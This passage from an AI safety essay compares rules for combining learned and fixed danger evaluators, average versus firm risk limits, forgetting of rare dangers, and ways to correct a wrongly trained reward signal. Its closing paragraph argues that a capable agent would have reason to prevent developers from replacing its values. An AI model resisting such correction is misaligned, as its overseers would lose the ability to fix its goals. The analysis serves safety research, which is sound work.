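Several predictors can also share one teaching signal. Byrnes notes in *Intro to brain like AGI safety 4 the short term predictor* that if they learn from it with different settings, together they can represent a range of possible outcomes. A guaranteed loss of 1 and a 2% chance of losing 50 have the same average, but a cautious designer might want the robot to treat them differently.

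### When to override the learned estimate

Byrnes's hardwired circuits can override a learned prediction in either direction, but the cost example suggests that the direction of the override matters. Suppose that the robot keeps its fixed evaluator after the learned one is ready, and that the two make mistakes independently.

| Rule after the learner is ready | Harms missed | False alarms | Cost |
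|---|---|---|---|
| Learned evaluator alone | 5% | 5% | 47 |
| Either evaluator can raise an alarm | 1.5% | 24% | 47 |
| Both evaluators must agree | 33.5% | 1% | 269 |

Letting the fixed evaluator raise extra alarms makes almost no difference to the cost here, because the extra false alarms cancel out the benefit. But if the cost of each harm were 500 instead of 50, the cost under this rule would be about 155, compared with 407 for the learned evaluator alone. Letting the fixed evaluator silence a learned alarm is much worse, because the robot then misses every harm that the fixed evaluator misses. Real evaluators often make the same mistakes, which would reduce the benefit of having two.

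The driving researchers disagree about how strict a limit should be. Hu and colleagues keep the average level of fear within a tolerable range, and argue against a rigid limit at every step. Rong and colleagues note that methods that limit the average need a lot of training data, but that a firm limit set too tightly makes the car miss rewards it could have earned safely.

Average fear can stay low even when one moment is dangerous. If fear is 0.1 on nine steps and 0.9 on the tenth, the average is 0.18, so the trip would satisfy a limit of 0.2 on average fear. It seems sensible to use firm limits for the few dangers that a program can measure reliably, such as the distance to the car in front, and averages for the rest.

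Lipton and colleagues offer another way to limit trust in an inaccurate fear model, by having the agent give the future less weight in planning than it deserves. They prove in their second theorem that this reduces the effect of the fear model's errors, but the agent may then neglect more distant rewards.

### Whether to stop learning

Freezing a trained evaluator protects it from drift but leaves it unable to recognise new dangers. If it keeps learning, it may forget old dangers, because a successful agent rarely meets the ones it has learned to avoid.

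Keeping every old experience does not solve this. Suppose an agent crashes four times in its first 1,000 steps and never again. Crashes make up 0.4% of its records at that point, but only 0.0004% after a million steps, so random training samples would almost never include one. Lipton and colleagues illustrate the problem with a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to remember not to. Their method avoids the problem by storing dangerous states separately.

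Songbirds have another solution. Asterisk describes how a young bird practises alone while dopamine cells signal whether each note is closer to or further from its tutor's song. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals and the song stays the same. A machine could also learn during practice and stop learning while it works, with developers testing each new version before release.

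Developers may also need to change the strength of the fixed signals during training. Byrnes thinks they could probably switch off a machine's curiosity drive once the machine has learned that seeking information is useful. Lipton and colleagues found that training was more stable when they increased the fear factor gradually from zero. The fear signal is then weakest when the agent knows least, which is harmless in an Atari game but could be dangerous for a car on a public road.

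### Correcting a wrong teaching signal

If the teaching signal rewards the wrong thing, more training will make a learned evaluator better at predicting the wrong thing.

Byrnes's model provides a useful check on whether the learner agrees with the fixed circuits that train it. After enough experience in a stable situation, those circuits should override the learner's predictions upward about as often as downward. If a robot's fixed circuits keep raising its estimate of danger, the learner is underestimating danger by their standard. But a balance between upward and downward overrides shows only that the learner agrees with the circuits. Checking whether the circuits themselves are right requires an independent standard, such as the gold model Gao and colleagues used.

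Good performance is not enough to show that a machine's evaluators work either, as Byrnes's bank-balance example illustrates. He also says that SM, a woman without an amygdala, more or less lacks negative social emotions but still has general intelligence. A machine with a missing or faulty evaluator might similarly pass every test of ability.

How quickly developers can correct a mistake depends on where it is. They could correct a fixed rule that combines predictions, like the one Byrnes proposes for the salt rats, without retraining the predictors that feed into it. If the mistake is in the signal that trained a predictor, they must also retrain the predictor, or its predictions will still reflect the old signal. LeCun's agent stores past states as well as their costs, so its developers could in principle rescore those states under the new rule and retrain the critic.

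LeCun's requirement that the intrinsic cost be closed to outside modification would rule this out. It would be better to require that the agent's own training cannot change the rule but its developers can. This is easy to specify but may be hard to enforce, because an agent that judges plans by its current values will usually give a low score to any plan in which somebody replaces those values. A sufficiently capable agent would therefore have a reason to prevent the correction. Developers would need to test the means of correction while the agent is still too weak to interfere with it.
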